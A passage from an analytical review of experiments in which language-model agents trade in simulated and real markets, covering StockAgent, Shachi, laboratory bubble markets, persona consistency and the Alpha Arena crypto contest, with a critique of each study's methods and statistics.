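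The agents also formed clusters that traded in similar ways. This could reflect a tendency of the model, but the agents also saw the same prices and messages, and they had only four personas. To investigate the cause, a researcher could check whether the clusters match the personas and whether they reappear when every agent has the same persona.

### Removing parts of the scenario

To measure the influence of external factors, Zhang, Liu and colleagues removed parts of the simulation one at a time, including loans, interest rate changes, the message board and financial data. They ran the full simulation with both GPT and Gemini but the reduced versions only with Gemini, so we don't know how GPT would have traded in those.

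The conclusion that tendencies persist depends on this missing information. The next table shows the average trade size. The figures for the full scenario are rounded from the StockAgent results, and the others are invented.

| | Full scenario | No message board, first case | No message board, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 8,000 | 4,000 | 80 |
| Gemini | 160 | 80 | 80 |

In the first case, removing the board halves the size of both models' trades, and GPT's trades are still fifty times as large as Gemini's. In the second case, the difference between the models disappears, which would mean that it depended on the board. Running only Gemini without the board gives the same result in both cases, so we couldn't tell the cases apart from that run alone.

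The removals are also weak evidence about Gemini itself. The study's 30 rounds are the three daily sessions of a single ten-day run, so each condition has only one series of prices. Without changes in interest rates, the price of share A reached 62.5, compared with 25 to 28 in the other removals, but a single run cannot show whether the price would reach 62.5 again with the same settings. The same limit applies to the finding, repeated in *A Survey of Financial AI* (2024), that information about interest rates significantly affected how often agents traded.

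Two other details make the results harder to trust. For share B, the published prices without the message board are identical to those without loans. Two runs of a market with 200 agents would hardly ever produce exactly the same prices, so one set of figures may be a copying mistake. Also, the first company report was scheduled for day 12, after the ten-day runs had ended. Removing financial data could therefore show only how the agents trade without whatever figures they would have had at the start, not how they respond to company reports.

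### How trades change the scenario

When the agents' trades set the prices, the scenario changes as the market runs. An agent that buys early can raise the price that every later agent sees. If the others treat the rise as a reason to buy, a small leaning can grow into a large difference between markets. A simple formula shows how this works:

price change = b + φ × previous price change

Here b is the price change that the agents' leaning produces in each session, and φ measures how strongly they follow the last price change. If b is 0.1% and the agents ignore past changes (φ = 0), the price changes add up to 3% over 30 sessions. With the same b and a φ of 0.8, they add up to about 13%.

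The same process magnifies chance. If a wealthy agent happens to buy a lot in the first session and pushes the price up by an extra 4%, the later effects bring the total to almost 20%. In this example, one chance purchase affects the price more than the shared leaning of all the agents. For questions about prices, a market with 200 agents is therefore closer to a single observation than to 200 independent ones.

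Following prices may also be a tendency of the model. Two models could be equally optimistic about a share and still produce very different prices, because one buys after a price rise and the other sells. The message board can also influence prices, since an agent that reads optimistic posts may buy and then write one of its own. If every agent in a market runs on the same model, the board may reflect that model's leanings. Final prices combine all of these influences, so they are a poor measure of any one of them.

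### A design that could answer the question

To find out whether a tendency persists, researchers would have to run every model in every scenario, which is called a crossed design. Even a small one, with two models, interest-rate changes on or off, and the message board on or off, has eight kinds of market, so ten runs of each would make 80 markets. Within each set of eight, they should reuse the same randomly assigned wealth, personas and trading order, so that GPT does not appear bolder just because its agents started richer.

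Each market would then give one figure, such as the logarithm of the average trade size. Logarithms are suitable because the effects are likely to be proportional. In the first case of the table above, removing the board cuts the gap between the models from 7,840 to 3,920 shares, but the gap on a logarithmic scale stays the same because GPT's trades are still exactly fifty times as large as Gemini's.

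The number of runs determines how small a change the experiment can detect. Suppose there are two models, two scenarios and n runs of each combination, and that the standard deviation between identical runs is s. Then

standard error of the average gap between models = s/√n

standard error of the change in the gap between scenarios = 2s/√n

The second standard error is twice as large, so measuring whether a tendency persists takes four times as many markets as measuring the tendency itself with the same precision. If s is 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, ten runs of each combination give standard errors of about 0.16 and 0.32. The second would be just small enough to detect a halving of the gap, which is a change of 0.69.

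A crossed design measures the total effect of changing the model, including any increase caused by price feedback. To isolate the model's direct response, researchers could pause the market at various points and show both models the same prices, messages and holdings, without carrying out their orders. They could also put both models in one market, so that both see the same prices, and vary how many agents run on each. Researchers should vary the instruction to trade as much as possible, too, because it relates directly to trade size.

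### The rebuilt version

In *Shachi*, Kuroki, Tian and colleagues (2025) rebuilt StockAgent with software that keeps an agent's model, persona, memory and tools separate, so that researchers can change one without changing the others. They had 50 agents trade for ten days, averaged the price changes over three runs with different random seeds, and compared the results with the prices produced by the original code.

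This tests whether the rebuilt market behaves like the original, but all the agents ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo, so it doesn't repeat the comparison with Gemini. Kuroki and colleagues also ran a mixed market of 25 GPT-4o agents and 25 GPT-3.5 agents, but they used it to measure how much prices moved overall, not to compare how the two models traded. They also ran the market with GPT-5, but only to see how long the simulation took.

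They did swap models in a different simulation, EconAgent, in which 100 agents decide how much to work and spend over 240 months. The economy showed the expected relationship between unemployment and inflation with every model, but GPT-4.1 Nano produced consistently higher unemployment than the other models, and GPT-4.1 produced much stronger growth. The choice of model can therefore change the level of an outcome even when the general pattern stays the same. A similar comparison would be possible in the rebuilt stock market.

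In another experiment by Kuroki and colleagues, the agents alternated between trading and using a simulated social network, where the main topic was Amazon's plan to open a physical shop. The researchers expected this to raise the price of the technology share. The agents placed 6.1% more orders to buy it and 8.5% fewer to sell it, yet its price rose less than in a market without the social network. These counts leave out the size of each order and the price at which the agent is willing to trade, so a few large or low-priced offers to sell can outweigh many small orders to buy. For the same reason, the price of 62.5 in StockAgent does not show that Gemini agents in general had become keener on share A.

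Kuroki and colleagues then simulated five days around the American tariff announcement of April 2025, adding one source of information at a time. The table gives the number of buy orders per sell order, averaged over five runs.

| Information available to the agents | Chemical share (A) | Technology share (B) |
|---|---|---|
| No news | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Headline about the coming tariffs | 0.51 | 0.45 |
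| Headline and a summary of research on tariffs | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Headline, summary and daily news | 0.44 | 0.55 |

A single headline almost halved the ratio for the chemical share, which is a large scenario effect. The agents also switched from preferring the chemical company's shares to preferring the technology company's once they could read daily news. Their initial preference may not be an inherent tendency either, because the chemical company's description mentions stable operations, while the technology company's mentions unreliable data and past problems with disclosure.

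The later rows are harder to interpret. The research summary reported that earlier tariff announcements had cut American share prices by 11.5% in total, but the agents that received it became slightly more willing to buy. Kuroki and colleagues suggest that the added knowledge made the agents react less to the headline. But the change is small, and without knowing how much the results varied between runs, we can't rule out noise. The researchers also added each source to the previous ones, so we can't tell what effect the daily news would have had without the summary.

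The researchers compared the last row with the share prices of real companies. ChatGPT suggested three American companies resembling each simulated one, and the researchers checked the matches. From 1 to 7 April, the chemical companies fell by an average of 19% and the technology companies by 10%, so the simulated agents had preferred the kind of share that fell less. But this was a single event with only two shares to choose from, so a random choice would have had a 50% chance of being right.

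### Do agents change their trading style as people do?

StockAgent gave each agent a persona and let it trade, but did not check whether the agents behaved as investors with such personalities should. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested this for one kind of decision, whether to switch between technical and fundamental trading. Technical traders look for patterns in prices and trading volumes, while fundamental traders study a company's accounts. Its agents traded every day and decided every ten trading days whether to switch.

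The agents traded five real American shares, including Microsoft and Caterpillar, throughout 2024. Their orders had no effect on prices, so differences between agents could not come from price feedback. Li and colleagues ran 32 agents on each of four models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-Chat and Qwen2.5-72B), with one agent for each combination of the two starting styles and four personality traits, which were each strong or weak.

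Behavioural finance, the study of how psychology affects investors, predicts that loss-averse traders will keep their current style after losses. It also predicts that traders who follow the crowd will switch to the more popular style, and that those who compare their wealth with what they could have had will switch when the other style has earned more. Traders who care about mispricing should move to the fundamental style when prices drift away from what companies seem to be worth.

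For each trait, Li and colleagues scored every agent on how well its decisions fitted the prediction. They then compared the 16 agents that had a strong version of the trait to the 16 that had a weak version. The table gives the proportion of the 256 possible strong–weak pairs in which the agent with the strong trait scored higher, counting ties as half. A trait with no effect would give about 0.5.

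| Trait | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Following the crowd | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Comparing wealth | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Sensitivity to mispricing | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

Loss aversion had a statistically significant effect in all four models. Among the other 12 results, only the two figures of 0.68 were significant, each with a p-value of 0.04. If none of these traits had any effect and the tests were independent, two or more significant results would still occur about 12% of the time. These two results are therefore weak evidence that Qwen follows crowds or that GPT-4o-mini compares its wealth.

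Two control experiments support the method. In the first, Li and colleagues tested simple programmed traders that followed rules from the financial literature, and all four traits had significant effects. In the second, they removed the traits from the language-model agents, divided the agents into random groups, and found no significant effects. The scoring can therefore detect the expected behaviour in at least one kind of trader, and it did not detect it in agents without the traits.

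The prompts make the loss-aversion result less surprising. Agents with the strong trait had instructions to postpone major switches after losses, which is the behaviour the test measured. Agents with the weak trait had instructions to cut losing positions decisively, so they were not a neutral baseline. The comparison therefore shows that the models followed opposing instructions, not that any of them is loss-averse by default.

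The failures are more informative because the prompts also told agents to follow the majority or to catch up with a richer alternative, yet the models did not make the predicted decisions. One possible reason is that the prompt for switching also told every agent to maximise profit, which may conflict with copying others. Li and colleagues conclude that the models mostly relied on rational, short-term considerations when responding to crowds and mispricing.

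The way the scores are calculated may explain some of the failures. The score for following the crowd averages how popular the other style was each time an agent switched. An agent that joined the majority five times would score no higher than one that joined an equally large majority once, so the score misses any effect on how often agents switch. The mispricing score depends on each share's return over the following 20 days, which the agents could not have known when they decided. Agents that cared about mispricing could therefore still score low if they judged prices differently from the researchers' formula.

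A related problem is that the loss-aversion score counts a fall in returns from one ten-day period to the next as a loss, even if the agent is still making money. An agent that earns 5% and then 3% gets a positive score for keeping its style, although it has lost nothing. Larger swings in returns also raise the score, so an agent could score highly because it held riskier shares.

Li and colleagues did not test which trading style each model prefers without a personality. All the runs began with 16 technical and 16 fundamental traders, but in the run that one printed example comes from, 25 agents were technical traders and 7 were fundamental traders by 6 August. The traits were evenly balanced, so a shared preference for technical trading could explain the shift. The technical style may also have earned more, as it had for the agent in the example. Researchers could help to separate these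 explanations by comparing how often the agents without traits in the control experiment chose each style after periods in which both had earned about the same.

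## Experimental markets where the true value is known

In laboratory markets where a share's true value is known, researchers can tell whether its price is too high. They could not do this for a price of 62.5 for share A in StockAgent, because the share had no correct price. In a 1988 experiment, Vernon Smith and two colleagues told people what dividends an invented share could pay, but the traders still drove its price far above its value before the price crashed. Economists call such a rise a bubble.

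Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, ran this kind of market with language models as the traders. Each period, a share pays either 0.4 or 1.0 units of cash with equal probability, an average of 0.7, and cash earns 5% interest. After 20 periods, the experimenters buy back every share for 14. A share held through the last period therefore brings in an average of 14.7, which is also what 14 units of cash would grow to. This makes the share worth 14 at the start of that period, and the same calculation gives 14 for every earlier one.

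true value = average dividend / interest rate = 0.7 / 0.05 = 14

A risk-averse agent should value the share at slightly less than 14, so risk aversion cannot explain a price above 14. Agents may pay more than 14 because they misjudge the share's value, but they may also do so because they expect to resell it to other traders at a higher price.

Ignorance is a less likely explanation, because the prompt gives the agent both the calculation of the true value and the answer, 14. It also describes the agent as a rational participant who wants only to maximise its final wealth.

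Each agent starts with 100 units of cash and four shares. In every period, all agents submit orders at once, and the software chooses the price at which the most shares change hands. Suppose buyers bid 16 for two shares, 15 for three more and 14 for another four, while sellers ask 13 for two shares and 15 for four more. At 15, buyers want five shares and sellers offer six, so five change hands. At 14 or 16, only two would, so the software sets the price at 15. Agents cannot borrow money or sell shares they don't own. They also forecast the price up to ten periods ahead and keep written notes from one period to the next.

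### How far prices strayed from 14

Ouyang and Sui tested fourteen models, none newer than the summer of 2025. In the single-model markets, all 20 agents ran on the same model. The table shows the typical distance between the price and 14, calculated as the square root of the published mean squared error. The last column is for markets in which half the agents ran on a different model.

| Model | Alone | Mixed |
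|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.7 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 10.3 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4o | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.3 | 1.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Grok 3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Cogito V2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2 | 2.9 |
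| DeepSeek V3 | under 0.1 | 1.4 |

All the single-model markets had the same rules, instructions and starting wealth, so any differences between them must come from the models or from chance. Price feedback can magnify chance differences, as in StockAgent, but this is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.1.

Models from the same developer can differ widely in their tendency to create bubbles. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had the worst bubbles, while its Llama 3.3 70B, a model of the same size, priced the share almost perfectly. Meta credited the improvements in Llama 3.3 mainly to new post-training, so post-training may be enough to remove a bubble.

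The agents in the markets with the best results hardly traded, which makes those results less impressive. In the single-model markets of DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3, the published variation in wealth between agents is zero. If some agents had bought shares from others, the random dividends would have made some agents richer than others. When no bid meets an offer, the software records the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest offer as the price. For example, if every agent bids 13 and asks 15, the recorded price is 14 although no share has changed hands. Not trading is reasonable when everyone agrees on the value, but it does not show that these models would correct a price that was already wrong.

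No one appears to have run this auction with the leading models of late 2026. The nearest thing is a simpler market in which Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Six agents forecast the price for 50 periods, and the software sets it with the formula

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

The true value is 3/0.05 = 60, because if everyone forecasts 60, the price is 63/1.05 = 60. But if everyone forecasts 100, the price is about 98, so forecasts are almost self-fulfilling.

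When all six agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash, they forecast 60 every time, and GPT-5 Mini's forecasts were very close to 60. Four other models, including OpenAI's o3, formed a bubble in every run, with the price above 300 for at least three consecutive periods. Human participants had formed bubbles in five of six markets. Saxena and colleagues suggest that bubbles require a model of middling ability, which can extrapolate a trend but can't work out the value. Qwen3-14B's results fit this explanation, since it formed bubbles when it reasoned before answering but none when its reasoning was switched off. The explanation is less consistent with o3's results, because o3 was one of the most capable models in the study.

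### Why an earlier study found rational traders

In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) had already run almost the same auction for 30 periods, with the same share and 20 agents per market. They concluded that models generally price the share close to its value and do not reproduce the bubbles that human traders produce, whereas Ouyang and Sui describe their agents as strikingly similar to human investors.

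Part of the disagreement is about what to compare the models with. Henning and colleagues compared them with people, and in their 19 human markets the average price was 31 and the highest was 102. The typical distance between the average human price and the true value of 14 was about 21, twice as large as for Llama 3.1 in the later study. A model's prices can therefore form a serious bubble and still be closer to the true value than people's prices are.

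But the two studies also got different results for the same models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had typical distances from 14 of only 0.7 and 0.9 in the earlier study, but 4.3 and 5.3 in the later one. Henning and colleagues seem to have averaged prices across three markets before calculating the error, which cancels out some of the deviations. Their published means and standard deviations imply distances of about 1.2 and 1.3 without this averaging, so most of the gap remains.

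Two differences between the studies may explain the gap. Henning and colleagues' prompt warned more than once that an agent who paid over 14 near the end might lose money. It also limited how high or low an order could be in each period, while the printed rules in Ouyang and Sui's later study contain no such limit. The number of markets may matter too, since Henning and colleagues ran only three per model. The studies may also have used different releases of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, since each name covers more than one. The information about the share's value cannot explain the gap. Ouyang and Sui told the agents that the value was 14, while Henning and colleagues left them to work it out, which should have made prices in the earlier study less accurate.

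To find the cause, researchers would have to test the same versions of these models under both prompts. Until they do, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accurate pricing in the earlier study seems to result from both the model and the scenario.

### Selling winners and following trends

Ouyang and Sui also examined each agent's trades, since prices result from the whole group's trading. They first looked for the disposition effect, the tendency to sell shares that have gained while keeping shares that have lost. They compared the latest price with the average price each agent had paid, counting its four original shares as bought at 14. An agent with a gain was four to five percentage points more likely to offer more shares than it bid for. When they accounted for the agent's price forecasts, the difference was 1.6 to 3.3 points.

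Ouyang and Sui call this a pronounced disposition effect, but much of it could be sensible trading. An agent that has bought nothing since the start has a gain when the price is above 14 and a loss when it is below. Since 14 is also the share's true value, the agent should sell when it has a gain and hold when it has a loss.

An agent that paid 20 and now sees a price of 18 would be a more informative case. The share is still overpriced, so an agent that cares about the share's true value should sell, but the disposition effect would make it keep the share. Researchers could isolate the effect by comparing agents that paid different prices but are in the same market and period. The published analysis adjusts for each market's average and each period's average, which does not remove the effect of a price that is high in one market at one time.

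The agents also extrapolated from recent price changes. When the price had risen 10% in the latest period, they forecast 3.5 to 4 percentage points more growth over the next two periods than they would have without the rise, and 4 to 6 points more over the next ten. Older price changes usually had less influence. Chen and colleagues had found the same pattern in single forecasts, but here the forecasts could affect the price.

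This makes it harder to call extrapolation a mistake. The share's value never changes, but if 20 copies of a model all expect the price to rise and buy shares, the price will rise. The rules also rewarded agents for predicting one another's behavior, because each forecast within 2.5 units of the actual price earned a bonus of 5, or up to 315 over the whole run. An agent that kept its starting cash and shares could expect to gain only about 258. Extrapolating ten periods ahead is harder to defend, because every agent knew that the share would end up worth 14.

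When an agent's forecast return over the shortest horizon was ten percentage points higher, the agent was 5 to 7 points more likely to be a net buyer in the next period. Ouyang and Sui contrast this with human investors, whose portfolios respond only weakly to their stated expectations. The comparison is loose, because the human research measures how people divide their money, while this result measures whether an agent is a net buyer. Ouyang and Sui attribute the link between forecasts and trades to the fact that a model writes its forecast before its orders, so the forecast is part of the text it continues when it writes them. If they are right, the link comes partly from the answer format, and asking for the orders first might weaken it.

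The agents' notes suggest that they speculated deliberately during the bubble. Ouyang and Sui had a DeepSeek model score the notes from 0 to 1 for twenty kinds of reasoning. When the price was above 14, the score for planning to resell at a higher price was 0.21 higher than at other times, and the score for following momentum was 0.18 higher. However, the scoring prompt also included how the price compared with the true value and how it had moved recently. This information may have led the model to read more speculation into ambiguous notes, so the researchers should repeat the scoring without it.

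### When different models share a market

In the mixed markets, 12 agents ran on one model and 12 on another. Mixing generally moved results towards the middle. The three most bubble-prone models had smaller errors than alone, and five of the six most accurate models had larger ones. Ouyang and Sui report that some pairs still did about as badly as the worse model on its own. Llama 3.1's error hardly fell, but they publish one figure per model, not per pair, so we can't tell which partner models didn't reduce it.

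Saxena and colleagues found that a minority of models can start a bubble that the others join. They put six different models in one market, and about half of the 50 runs produced a bubble, though only two of the models formed bubbles on their own. They also placed a single Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5 Mini agent among five Qwen3-14B agents, and that agent first forecast 60 but soon switched to following the trend.

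That was the right response, because agents earned money for accurate forecasts, and a forecast of 60 earns nothing when the price is 500. Gemini earned 536 per period and GPT-5 Mini 320, out of a possible 1,300. Gemini's justifications described what the other agents were likely to forecast, and prices in its markets rose and crashed faster than in markets with six Qwen agents. GPT-5 Mini slowed the bubbles. Testing Gemini only among copies of itself, where it always forecast the true value of 60, would therefore have missed how readily it speculates.

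The earlier auction gives another reason not to judge a trader by its prices alone. Henning and colleagues put six models in one market, with four agents each, and found that Mistral Large and Gemini 1.5 Pro finished with the most wealth, about 689 each. GPT-4o finished with 671, although it had priced the share more accurately than either of them in markets with only one model. An agent that never traded could expect to finish with about 674, so the models gained or lost very little by trading with each other.

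Models with equal numbers of agents in a market may also have unequal influence, because some may trade more than others. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, ran markets with five agents from each of three small open models. When they changed a layoff announcement from factual to explanatory, Mistral's share of the orders in that trading round rose from 17.5% to 57.4%. The stock had no known true value, so the experiment cannot show whether this made prices more or less accurate.

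### Could the models be repeating a textbook?

Finance textbooks describe both the disposition effect and the 1988 experiment, so the agents may have behaved like human traders because they were trained on descriptions of that behavior. Ouyang and Sui say they cannot settle this, but they give three reasons to think the agents were doing more than imitating.

Some patterns appear only when many agents interact. For example, the price tended to rise after periods when agents bid for more shares than they offered, as it does in human markets, and agents traded more when their forecasts differed more. But these patterns are weak evidence, because almost any group of traders would produce them. An excess of bids usually pushes a price up, and people who agree on a price have little reason to trade.

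They also point out that the agents responded in the expected direction when prompts encouraged or discouraged particular biases. But a model that had learned about momentum from a textbook could also follow an instruction to chase it. Their remaining argument, that the models differed too much to be copying one template, is stronger. Even so, the models may have memorised different amounts, and one that recognises the experiment could just as well give the textbook's rational answer.

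Saxena and colleagues, whose market copies an experiment published in 2008, tested whether the models recognised it. They gave each model the instructions and asked it to identify the experiment and its main result. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini, GPT-4.1 and o3 could do both, but none could report how high the bubbles had been. Of these four, only o3 formed bubbles. Qwen3-14B, which resembled people most closely overall, showed no sign of recognising the experiment. Recognising the experiment therefore does not reliably lead a model to form bubbles, and a model can form them without recognising it. A model could still have learned to follow trends from ordinary writing about markets, which this test would not detect.

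### Changing the price with a prompt

Ouyang and Sui then added instructions to every agent's prompt. For each of the twenty kinds of reasoning, one version encouraged it and another discouraged it. The table shows the average prices for some of these versions. (The paper's text describes these figures as reasoning scores, but those run from 0 to 1, so the figures must be prices.) Without any added instruction, the average price was 16.96.

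| Target of the instruction | Encouraged | Discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that "this time is different" | 22.53 | 14.91 |
| Following momentum | 22.28 | 15.44 |
| Buying in order to resell at a higher price | 22.02 | 15.44 |
| Extrapolating from past prices | 20.15 | 14.73 |
| Claiming private information | 17.53 | 14.98 |
| Following the crowd | 17.06 | 16.46 |
| Disposition effect | 15.22 | 16.45 |
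| Loss aversion | 14.09 | 16.80 |

The instructions changed prices substantially. Agents normally overpriced the share by 2.96. Discouraging extrapolation cut this overpricing by three quarters, while telling agents that this time was different nearly tripled it. Of the 40 comparisons with the normal price, 14 were statistically significant, compared with about two expected by chance alone.

Neither version of the disposition instruction had a significant effect, which is some evidence that the disposition effect did not cause the bubbles. Traders who sell quickly after a gain should hold a rising price down. Encouraging loss aversion brought the price almost exactly to 14, so the instruction that corrected prices best also made agents more biased by the usual standard.

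It is less clear that the discouraging prompts worked by removing the bias they named. The prompt that discouraged claims of private information lowered the price by almost 2, although no agent had any private information. Ouyang and Sui explain that these prompts also directed attention towards fundamentals, statistical discipline and risk control. The prompt against momentum, for instance, told agents to give priority to the constant true value. A reminder of that value might therefore have worked as well as an instruction about any particular bias. Testing this would require a control prompt that only repeats that the share is worth 14.

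Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could require instructions of this kind in trading systems. The same results show that a different instruction could easily have the opposite effect, and a trader who profits from rising prices might prefer to use it.

In this experiment, the models overpriced a share whose value they knew, without any instruction to speculate, so they do have a default tendency. But it is hardly a fixed trait, since a short instruction can mostly remove the overpricing or triple it. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) found similar flexibility in a different experiment. The models relied more on their own information than people did, but followed the crowd when the researchers explicitly guided them to.

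The differences between models may persist even when instructions change how much the models overprice the share. Ouyang and Sui pooled the models when they tested the instructions, so we don't know whether Llama 3.1 would still overprice the share more than DeepSeek V3 if both received the same warning.

### Agents that keep to an assigned strategy

Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, went further and gave each agent a whole strategy in a sentence or two of its prompt. An agent could be a value investor, a momentum trader or a market maker, which offers to buy slightly below the current price and sell slightly above it. The agents, all based on GPT-4o, traded a share that paid an average dividend of 1.40. The interest rate was 5%, so the share's true value was 28.

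Lopez-Lira tested how agents responded to mispricing by varying the price from 0.1 to 3.5 times the true value while keeping the rest of the scenario the same. Agents prompted as value investors tended to buy below the true value and sell above it. Those prompted as momentum traders relied less on the true value and more on recent prices. Every agent ran on the same model, so the prompts must have caused these differences.

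Lopez-Lira concludes that the agents follow their instructions even when this loses money, and that they do not pursue profit unless told to. He gives no figures for the losses. Losses alone would not prove his conclusion, because an agent trading for profit can also lose money through a bad forecast. Better evidence would be an agent that buys when it forecasts a fall in the price. The agents recorded a price target with every order, so his data could show how often this happened.

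Models do not always follow such instructions. In the trading-style experiment, Li and colleagues told agents to follow the majority or to copy a more successful style, but mostly did not find the predicted behaviour. It may be easier for a model to keep to one simple strategy than to decide when to switch.

Prices in Lopez-Lira's markets seemed to correct more readily when they started too low than when they started too high. A price that started at 14, half the true value of 28, rose towards 28, but one that started at 56 stayed far too high for all 15 periods. Either an inherent lean towards optimism or the scenario itself could have produced this asymmetry. Two of the eight agents were told to be optimistic and none to be pessimistic, and agents who thought the share overpriced could sell only the shares they owned. The experimenter also did not buy the shares back in a final period,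 so the price did not have to fall to 28 by any set date. The asymmetry did not appear in every market. In an example elsewhere in the paper, a price that also started at 56 fell to 28 after one period.

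## Trading with real money: Alpha Arena

In October 2025 the American research firm Nof1 began Alpha Arena, a contest in which six language models each had $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency on a real exchange for 17 days. The trading was live, so look-ahead bias was not a problem. Nof1 wrote in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* that it wanted to uncover the models' "implicit biases and default trading behavior". Four of the models were American (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and two were Chinese (Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.1). All six were about a year old by late 2026.

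The models traded perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies. These contracts follow the price of a coin and have no expiry date. The models could go long or short and use leverage, which means holding a position worth more than the money put up for it. Every two to three minutes, each model received recent prices, trading volumes, technical indicators and the state of its account, but no news. To open a position, it had to specify its leverage, its confidence from 0 to 1, and an exit plan with one price for taking a profit and another for accepting a loss.

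One trade shows how large the bets were. On the second day, with about $10,260 in its account, Claude opened a long position worth about $67,000 in bitcoin. The price rose 2.8% to Claude's profit target, triggering an automatic sale that made about $1,840 before fees, or 18% of the account. A 1.5% fall to its stop-loss price would have cost about $1,030.

### Different habits from the same instructions

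The table gives each model's final balance and the habits that Nof1 observed in the contest and in several trial runs before it.

| Model | Final balance | Observed habits |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,232 | Largest positions, highest stated confidence, closest exit prices |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | Distant exit prices |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6,919 | Hardly any short positions, only one or two positions at a time |
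| Grok 4 | $5,469 | Frequent short positions, longest holding times, distant exit prices |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4,329 | Frequent short positions, most trades |
| GPT-5 | $3,733 | Frequent short positions, lowest stated confidence |

The balances follow from the profits and losses in Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives GPT-5 a higher balance of $4,126, from a post by Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, but notes that the contest's website showed worse results. The lower balance based on Protos' figures is almost certainly right, because Stocktwits' *Alibaba’s Qwen3-Max Tops Crypto Trading Challenge Against Five AI Models* reports a 62.66% loss for GPT-5, which matches it to within a dollar or so. Azhang's figures for the other three losing models also differ from the final ones, so he may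 have posted them before those models had closed all their positions.

Gemini made 238 trades and Claude made 38. According to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), Qwen made only 43. Yet Qwen paid $1,654 in fees, more than Gemini's $1,331. Qwen paid about $38 per trade, and Gemini about $5.60. Fees depend mainly on the value of a trade, so Qwen's average trade was probably about seven times as large as Gemini's. This is partly because Qwen's account grew while Gemini's shrank, but the fees still support what Nof1 says about position sizes.

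Some of these habits are related. Nof1's prompt tied the size of a position to the model's stated confidence, so Qwen's high confidence may have caused its large positions. A model that puts most of its money into one trade also has little left for others, which would explain why Qwen, like Claude, usually held only one or two positions.

### Why the habits are better evidence than the ranking

The contest contained fewer independent bets than its six coins suggest, because cryptocurrencies tend to rise and fall together. If every pair of n coins has a correlation of ρ, then dividing money equally among all n spreads the risk only as well as dividing it among

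n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

unrelated coins. With six coins and an assumed correlation of 0.8, this is 6/5, or 1.2 coins. A model that was long in all six was in effect making one large bet on the whole market.

Leverage magnified the effect of luck on the results. Suppose prices typically move 4% a day and a trader's position is worth three times the account. Over 17 days, chance alone would give the trader's result a standard deviation of about 4% × 3 × √17, or 49%. The winner and the loser finished 85 percentage points apart, which is less than two of these standard deviations.

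The result also depended on when the contest ended. AI World's *AI Agents against the Market* (2025) reports that DeepSeek led with more than $23,000 on 27 October, two days before all six accounts fell sharply. If the contest had ended on 27 October, DeepSeek would have won instead, and both it and Qwen would have seemed to have doubled their money through skill.

Ross (2025), in *Zero alpha*, simulated traders that chose at random among the same coins, with similar leverage and a similar number of trades. By the time the best model had more than doubled its money, about 10% of the random traders had done as well. With six independent random traders, there would be a 47% chance that at least one would do that well. By the end of the contest, the models' results looked no better than random.

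The evidence for a model's habits comes from many more decisions. Claude's preference for long positions appeared over 38 trades, although these were not independent either, since one forecast of a rising market may keep a model long for days. The trial runs are stronger evidence, because Nof1 reports that the rankings changed from run to run while the habits stayed consistent. However, it does not give the number of runs or figures for each one, so we can't check how consistent the habits were.

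The models' prompts also differed once trading began, because each prompt included the model's own trading account. A model that lost money on the first day received different information from one that made a profit. Early luck could influence later behaviour, though it would be unlikely to produce the same habits in every trial run.

Ross suspects that the differences come only from the models' preferences for outputting certain words. This could be true of Claude if, for example, it gives a higher probability to "buy" than to "sell" in almost any context. That would still be an inherent tendency, but it might disappear if Claude had to express its decision in another format, such as a percentage of the portfolio.

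### Changes to the prompt

Nof1 also reports that the models were highly sensitive to small changes in the prompt. Early versions listed market data from newest to oldest. Several models read the list in the opposite order, even though the prompt stated the order, so they mistook a rise for a fall. Using "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing also made the models' behaviour inconsistent. These examples show that models misread prompts, but not that rewording can make a cautious trader bold. Sina says that slight rewording greatly changed how often models traded, how large their positions were and whether they went long or short, but gives no figures.

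Nof1 made a larger change after early tests, in which the models traded so often for such small gains that fees dominated their results. It required exit plans, allowed leverage and encouraged fewer, larger positions. Two of the recorded habits, the number and size of trades, therefore depend partly on these instructions. The differences between models are still informative because all six received them.

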